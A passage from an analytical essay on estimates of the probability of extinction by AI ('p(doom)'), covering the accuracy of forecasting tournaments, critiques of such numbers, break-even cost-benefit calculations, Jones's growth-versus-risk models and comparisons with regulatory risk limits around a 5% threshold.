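| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
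| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But they all depended on progress in similar AI models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The experts may also have expected fast progress in general and happened to be right about AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 from experts and 320,000 from superforecasters.

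### Whether accuracy favours either side

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In this tournament, accuracy in the short run did not go with a particular view of the long run. This weakens two common arguments that assume it does. Sceptics often say that people should trust the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI because superforecasters have the best records. Others say that people should trust the AI experts' 3% because the experts understand the technology and were less surprised by it.

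Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, sided with the sceptics in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They distrust all the estimates, but wrote that anyone who does give them weight should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of subject experts, because past research found that subject experts forecast less accurately. The XPT's resolved questions do not support that preference.

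A reader who had relied entirely on superforecasters therefore has a reason to give the experts some weight. Doing so wouldn't bring the estimate for extinction alone to 5%, since both groups' medians are below that. Superforecasters have a more specific reason to raise their estimates because they underestimated AI progress, but their conditional forecasts showed that earlier AGI alone would bring them only to about 1%.

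The lack of correlation is also limited evidence. Some participants may be much better than others at judging risks decades ahead, and 38 questions over three years might not be enough to identify them. More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Forecasts made for 2025

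A more worried group was better at forecasting AI benchmark results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with two other organisations to check forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters thought it had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

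| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
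| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of these forecasts were less bold than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. OpenAI had rated the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as "medium", and the forecasters gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating to "high", which it did. Many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. These misses matter more here than the successes on benchmarks, because extinction would also be an effect outside the laboratory.

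People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-range forecasts as people who expected it later. As in the XPT, short-range accuracy didn't favour one view of the longer term, although this comparison grouped people by when they expected HLMI, not by their estimates of the risk.

The same problem now applies to AI forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers now need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of question.

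### How many events it takes to check a forecast of 5%

Even for ordinary events, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster's 5% should have been 2%. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 200 unrelated events, and a critic thinks the true rate is 2%. About ten of the events should happen if the forecaster is right, and about four if the critic is right. A judge might side with the forecaster if at least eight happen, and with the critic otherwise. The judge would then wrongly side with the forecaster about 5% of the time if the true rate is 2%, and wrongly side with the critic about 21% of the time if it is 5%. Researchers commonly accept error rates of about this size.

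The general formula for the number of events is

n = [(1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²,

where a is the rate that the judge assumes unless the count is strong evidence against it, and b is the rival rate. It gives about 190 events if the judge starts from 2% and about 250 if the judge starts from 5%. With only 38 events, there is a 14% chance that none would happen even if the true rate were 5%.

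The events also have to be independent. If they come in groups of ten that either all happen or all don't, 200 events provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that a habit of exaggerating very small risks is "empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster had the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

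But most of those 100 million forecasts are irrelevant, since the two forecasters differ only on events with a probability below 1%. A judge could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If these are really one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of about 300 will happen. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of none happening would be less than 5%. The judge can therefore detect the habit for ordinary rare events, but can't find out this way whether the forecaster also exaggerates the risk of extinction.

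### The case that the numbers are worthless

Critics of p(doom) estimates became much more vocal after Hubinger's post in September 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) criticises Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling such odds "moods with decimal points".

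Narayanan and Kapoor give the most careful version of the argument, which has six premises:

1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify it to those who doubt it.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability only with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI.
4. No reliable theory predicts how AI and society will develop.
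5. Success on other questions doesn't demonstrate skill on this one.
6. Averaging many unjustified estimates doesn't produce a justified one.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

The need for justification is a principle about legitimate government, and estimates that don't meet it may still be informative. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for lawmakers, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

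The critics are largely right about forecasts based on past cases. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison, while the reference classes for AI gave answers that differed by factors of thousands. More data might not solve this. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span only about three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends the pattern by seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the result a thousand times smaller.

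Forecasts of asteroid risk rest on a usable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Carlsmith's six premises organize the argument about AI, but the probabilities assigned to them are still judgements.

Gold makes a similar point about expertise. Epidemiologists who gave forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but forecasters of extinction by AI have no equivalent evidence. Gold adds that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019, which is a weaker point because people with longer careers haven't observed an extinction either.

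Taking the median made the XPT's short-range forecasts much more accurate, because individual errors partly cancelled out. This counts against Shendruk, who argues that averaging many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. But a median can't remove errors that most people share, and titotal describes two that could produce a figure of exactly 5%. In an example of the first, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a huge eruption within 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%. The second error is copying a prominent thinker's guess of 5%.

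Both errors could have affected the surveys of AI researchers, whose median has been 5% since 2016. But titotal also lists errors in the other direction, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present or avoiding frightening information. These possible errors make the 5% less reliable, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

Nobody can justify treating an estimate of 5% as more accurate than one of 2%, but experts' estimates can still be weak evidence that the risk is worth examining.

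Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions what the forecasts are for, since people also make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. For example, a large mainframe maker once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider that much of it might come from laptops and game consoles. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters as a guide to larger ones. Shendruk's main practical worry is that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, of which the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,600. That is a reason to give extinction less attention, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

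### Deciding without a number

Defenders of the numbers reply that people have to make decisions about AI anyway. Gowers is deeply uncertain about the risk, but agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety. He explains that if the mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter says that people who work on preventing an AI takeover should have models that give a rough probability of a takeover.

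Gowers's calculation, however, needs only the amount by which the mathematicians would reduce the risk, not the total risk, and that amount may be even harder to estimate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that is mainly about when AGI will arrive. They argue that a 20% forecast is little help in judging whether a given action would change the probability. They recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But planners still need a rough sense of likelihood to decide which of the countless possible disasters to plan for.

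Another reply, from a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, is that most people probably already have an implicit p(doom), even if they refuse to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to rely on such estimates themselves when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* existential risk, since this compares the risk with and without restrictions. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but a reader commenting on their essay suggested that, given the uncertainty, the policies should also help if the risk is high.

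This reply works against critics who reject all estimates and then make confident claims about the risk themselves, but it doesn't make anyone's implicit estimate accurate. A person may also have no exact number in mind, only a feeling that one in a million is too low and 50% too high.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes the more modest case that a number is a good way to start a conversation about the reasons behind it. Harford doubts this. Two people who give numbers for the same clear outcome and date can at least see where they disagree, which they can't do by saying "I'm worried about AI". But if neither gives reasons, the conversation won't get much further.

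### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A person with an imprecise probability uses a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1% to 15%, instead of a single number. In the earlier choice between two tickets, they might have no preference between the AI ticket and the urn ticket when 5 of the urn's 100 balls are red, and still have none if 4 or 6 were red. They would prefer the AI ticket only if no balls were red, and the urn ticket only if more than 15 were.

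A forecaster can answer yes or no to the threshold question only if their whole range of estimates falls on one side of 5%. Someone with a range from 1% to 15% can't give either answer. Leaving the question open is more honest than choosing 5.1% or 4.9%, but a decision that depends on the threshold then needs another rule, such as preparing for the top of the range.

Ranges also describe a group better than its median does. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, which spans the 5% threshold. Three quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less, well below it.

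In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes separating the evidence for a catastrophe from ignorance about it. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn calls the share that the evidence supports "Belief", which is 1/6 because you know of one star. "Plausibility" is the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, which is 4/6 because the three hidden sides might also have stars. If asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

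For AI, an expert would give three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). The expert's p(doom) is then C / (C + N). An expert who thinks the evidence is nearly complete and mostly reassuring might give 5% for C, 95% for N and 0% for I, which makes p(doom) 5%. An expert who thinks there is hardly any evidence might give 0.1% for C, 1.9% for N and 98% for I, and would also have a p(doom) of 5%.

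Similarly, people with very different probabilities may agree about the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study could both have had a Belief of 0.05% even though their initial probabilities were 250 times apart. The sceptics would have seen much more evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so this is only a possibility.

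Combining experts is the weak point of the method. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the most common rule keeps only the cases where they agree and gives

(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 4.2%.

The result is either far above 5% or just below it, depending on what the experts meant by the part they didn't mention. The calculation behind the 4.2% also starts from a probability of 50%, so an answer of 15% counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from 1% and their separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, combining those estimates by the ordinary rules of probability would give 81%.

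Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". The practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on any of the rules, is that policymakers who ask an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

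## What would follow from an answer above or below 5%

Someone who puts the risk between 1% and 15% can't say whether it is above 5%, but that range may still be enough to decide what to do. That depends on what the question is asking and whether the answer would change any decision.

### Three readings of the question

"Is the risk above 5%?" can be a question about a person's own belief, which they can test by choosing between the urn ticket and the AI ticket. Only the person choosing can answer it, and two people can give opposite answers without either being wrong about what they believe.

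It can also be a question about a published figure, such as a survey median, which anyone can look up once the survey is out.

When people argue about whether the risk from AI is above 5%, they usually mean whether the evidence supports a figure that high, regardless of what anyone believes. New evidence can make one answer more reasonable than the other, but no event will settle the question. Even if humanity is thriving in 2100, 6% may have been the right estimate in 2026.

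A bet therefore has to be about a published figure. Traders on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) bet on whether the median for the worst of ESPAI's five outcomes will be ">5%" in the next survey. In May 2026 the price implied a 69% chance, although the median had been exactly 5% in all three published rounds. Another 5% should count as no, and at least one trader, an automated account, reads the rule that way. The market's creator has clarified only that the 2024 survey is the one that counts. The number traders are betting on already exists, because AI Impacts has run that survey but not published it.

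The median will pass 5% if more than half of the respondents answer above 5%. In 2023 that share was between 38% and 50%, so a rise of about 12 points would be enough even from 38%. One argument in the automated trader's forecast was that many people use 5% as a placeholder for a small but real risk, which would keep the median at 5%. The forecast still gave "yes" about a 55% chance.

Either result would show what AI researchers thought in 2024 about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming someone builds it, but not whether the risk before 2100 is above 5%.

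Campaigners and journalists often use a published figure to support a claim about the evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to superintelligence. To show a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, it cites the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But the other 62% gave it less than 10%, and a count of opinions is only weak evidence about the risk itself.

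### What a yes-or-no answer loses and gains

Forecasters who estimate 0.01% and 4.9% both answer no, although the second estimate is 490 times the first, and those who estimate 5.1% and 99% both answer yes.

A median can also hide large changes. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* shows every answer from 2016 and 2022 in order of size. The median was the same in both years, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance was 3% in 2016 and clearly larger in 2022.

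Asking about several thresholds recovers much of the detail that a single threshold loses. Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI* gave an 84% chance that the median will be above 5%, 69% above 10%, 25% above 20%, 8% above 50% and 5% above 80%. Subtracting adjacent figures gives a 15% chance of a median between 5% and 10%, and a 44% chance of one between 10% and 20%. Only 17 people had traded, so the numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a forecast.

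People can often answer a question about a single threshold when they can't name a number. A threshold also makes people who would have rounded to 5% choose a side, though mentioning 5% may influence those who had no number in mind. Traders may prefer thresholds too. Under Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, which asks for a number, one trader suggested an over/under market instead, explaining that people have to stake a lot to win a little if the realistic range is 5% to 35%.

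Public warnings often state the risk as "more than" some number. Evan Hubinger's post gave a lower limit and no best estimate, and CBS News also gave only a lower limit in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A reader can't tell from "more than 10%" whether the speaker's own estimate is 11% or 60%.

### The break-even probability

A measure against AI risk is worth its cost if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger. Write C for the cost, f for the share of the risk that the measure removes, L for the loss if the catastrophe happens, and p for its probability. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the total is C + (1 − f) × p × L. The measure is worthwhile when p × f × L is greater than C, so the break-even probability is

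p* = C / (f × L).

We can use $8,000 trillion for L, which is $1 million for each of 8 billion people. This figure is low because the US government generally values a life at about $10 million when it sets safety rules, and because the figure leaves out everyone not yet born.

If a research programme costs $100 billion and removes 1% of the risk, its break-even probability is 0.1 / (0.01 × 8,000), or about 0.13%, with money in trillions of dollars. If a slowdown of AI development costs $110 trillion in lost output, roughly what the world produces in a year, and removes half of the risk, its break-even probability is 110 / (0.5 × 8,000), or about 2.8%.

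Neither figure is close to 5%. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% is high enough to justify the research but not the slowdown. The XPT experts' 3% is high enough to justify both, though only just for the slowdown. The 2023 sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe is slightly too low to justify either. The person with a range from 1% to 15% should clearly fund the research, because the whole range is above 0.13%, but the range doesn't settle whether to support the slowdown.

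These results depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Break-even for the research | Break-even for the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.13% | 2.8% |
| Each life is worth $10 million | 0.013% | 0.28% |
| The measure removes a tenth as much of the risk | 1.3% | 27.5% |
| The loss comes in 2060, discounted at 3% a year | 0.34% | 7.5% |

The share of the risk that a measure would remove is probably the hardest input to estimate. It could be negative, for example if a slowdown in careful countries let careless ones take the lead, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify the measure. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Many people would consider extreme suffering worse than death, which would lower the break-even point for preventing it. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be a smaller loss, which would raise the break-even point.

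The formula also shows why a decision-maker needs more than a yes-or-no answer. With the original assumptions, the slowdown's expected net benefit in trillions of dollars is 4,000 × p − 110. That is an expected gain of $86 trillion if the risk is 4.9%, but an expected loss of almost $110 trillion if it is 0.01%. A government that knew only that the risk was below 5% couldn't tell whether to expect a gain or a loss.

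A measure breaks even at a risk of exactly 5% only if its cost divided by the fraction of the risk it removes (C / f) is $400 trillion. It would have to cost $4 trillion if it removed 1% of the risk, and $200 trillion if it removed half. Such measures are worth their cost only if the risk is above 5%, but nobody chose the threshold with them in mind.

Counting future generations makes L far larger and pushes the break-even point towards zero. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand. They argue that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

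### Jones's models of growth and risk

The formula counts the benefits of AI only as part of what would be lost in a slowdown. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones focuses on those benefits and asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth.

In the main version of the model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and people can expect to live 100 years. AI raises growth to 10%, but adopting it carries a one-off probability that everyone dies at once. If total expected well-being is U₀ without AI and U₁ with AI that goes well, the largest acceptable risk is

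1 − U₀ / U₁.

The answer depends on the utility function, the rule that converts consumption into well-being. Economists describe its shape with a number, γ, which is higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, when γ is 1, but well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Jones sets the function's scale by valuing a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption.

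| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because on this scale Americans already have six sevenths of the greatest possible well-being. Ordinary growth would in time deliver half the value of the missing seventh, so AI adds only the other half, which is one fourteenth, or 7.1%. The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Halving the death rate therefore raises the acceptable risk about sixfold when γ is 2, and fourteenfold when γ is 3.

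One of these cut-offs, 4.9%, is almost exactly 5%. Someone who accepts that row's assumptions and expects no medical benefits should reject AI if the risk is 5% and accept it if the risk is 4.8%. But two people who agree that the risk is 5% can reach opposite conclusions because one has a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 3, or because only one of them expects AI to cure cancer. The model also implies that poorer people should accept larger risks than richer people because they have more to gain from growth.

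In a simpler version of the model, the choice can depend sharply on the level of risk. AI raises growth to 10% for as long as people use it, but carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. People should use it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. A year of life is worth 6 today. With a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10, so if γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years. That would make them 55 times richer if they survive, with a one in three chance of extinction. With a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below the value of a year of life, so they should never use AI.

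The models leave out several reasons for caution, and Jones doesn't claim the numbers settle whether to stop AI. In them, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. They also leave out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. An online extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the possibility of a pause and of growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI, both of which weaken the case for accepting high risk.

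In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and calculates the best amount to spend on safety. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. It also assumes that people care only about their own lives, which they each value at $10 million. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national output every year. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%.

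Below some level of risk, the best amount is zero. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

(share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove) × (years until the danger) × (willingness to pay) > 1.

Willingness to pay is the expected value of the lives at stake, measured in years of output. In the main case it is 1% × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6, where 1% is the ten-year risk and 120 is the approximate value, in years of consumption, of the average American's remaining life ten years from now. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls in proportion to the risk and reaches 1 at a ten-year risk of about 0.33%, so in this case spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is higher than that.

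The figures for how well spending works are guesses. If spending worked a fifth as well, the best amount to spend would be zero even at a 1% risk. To allow for this, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Jones told Gilson (2026) that a risk of just 1% justifies spending on a scale that matters to the whole economy, and that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now. One percent of American output would be over $310 billion a year.

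### Limits for nuclear plants, aircraft and AI

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set limits far below 5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight.

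A 5% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, gives each person about a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying from it each year. That is seven times the limit above which British regulators consider a risk unacceptable, and about 700 times the level they consider broadly acceptable. Over 74 years, those two annual limits add up to 0.74% and 0.0074%.

The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% lies between them. In many industries, a company with a risk in this range must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The experts' 3% would be unacceptable. By this standard, risks of 4.9% and 5.1% are almost equally bad, and both are far too high.

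Even this comparison is lenient, because it covers only the risk to each individual. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, though none of these limits was meant for 8 billion deaths. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

However, regulators also consider benefits. They may look at the risks people already accept in everyday life, copy the limits used in other industries, or compare costs with benefits. Electricity can be made without nuclear plants, but AI might cure diseases that nothing else could. Koessler and colleagues think AI may be too different from other industries for regulators to copy those limits, and they don't propose a number themselves.

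Koessler and colleagues think limits on risk would be useful. A company that decides in advance how much risk is acceptable can't as easily justify whatever risk it later estimates. But it also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and AI risk is so hard to estimate that a company facing a 5% limit could probably find a way to report 4.9%. They therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on what a model can do, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon, because tests can measure this more reliably. Risk estimates would help companies decide which abilities are too dangerous, but wouldn't be the only basis for that decision.

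Their limits would apply to single decisions, such as whether to release a model, whereas the 5% figure covers the risk from all AI until 2100. If society accepted a 5% total risk and 1,000 releases contributed equally to it, each could add only about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,500. If a company accepted a 5% risk for one release, that release would use up the entire total.

### Whether 5% deserves its place in the debate

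Five percent is a reasonable line between a serious possibility and a remote one. Most people would not board a plane with a one in twenty chance of crashing, and a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that when informed people give catastrophe a substantial probability, others should examine the danger instead of dismissing it as science fiction. Setting a threshold makes "substantial" specific enough to debate.

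Everyday language is much less definite. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September, in which 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. One person's moderate risk may be 2% and another's 30%, so we can't tell from the poll how many Americans would say yes to the 5% question.

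But people disagree about where a serious risk ends and a remote one begins. According to *Dissolving AI Risk*, the Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, used 3% as an example of an outlandishly low estimate of the risk of an AGI catastrophe. The typical superforecaster would have found 3% outlandishly high.

People also form views on policy without deciding how likely catastrophe is. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Only 37% had called the risk significant or almost certain, so at least 11% of all respondents wanted a pause without rating the risk that high. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of them may put the risk below 5% but favour slowing down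 because they worry about lost jobs or cyberattacks, or because they consider even a 2% chance of extinction too high.

The XPT is good evidence that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability, since its experts and superforecasters both wanted AI to get the largest share of any extra resources. That agreement covered only small additions to existing efforts. The two groups' median probabilities of extinction by AI fall on opposite sides of 2.8%, the threshold for the slowdown in the example above, so they support opposite decisions about it.
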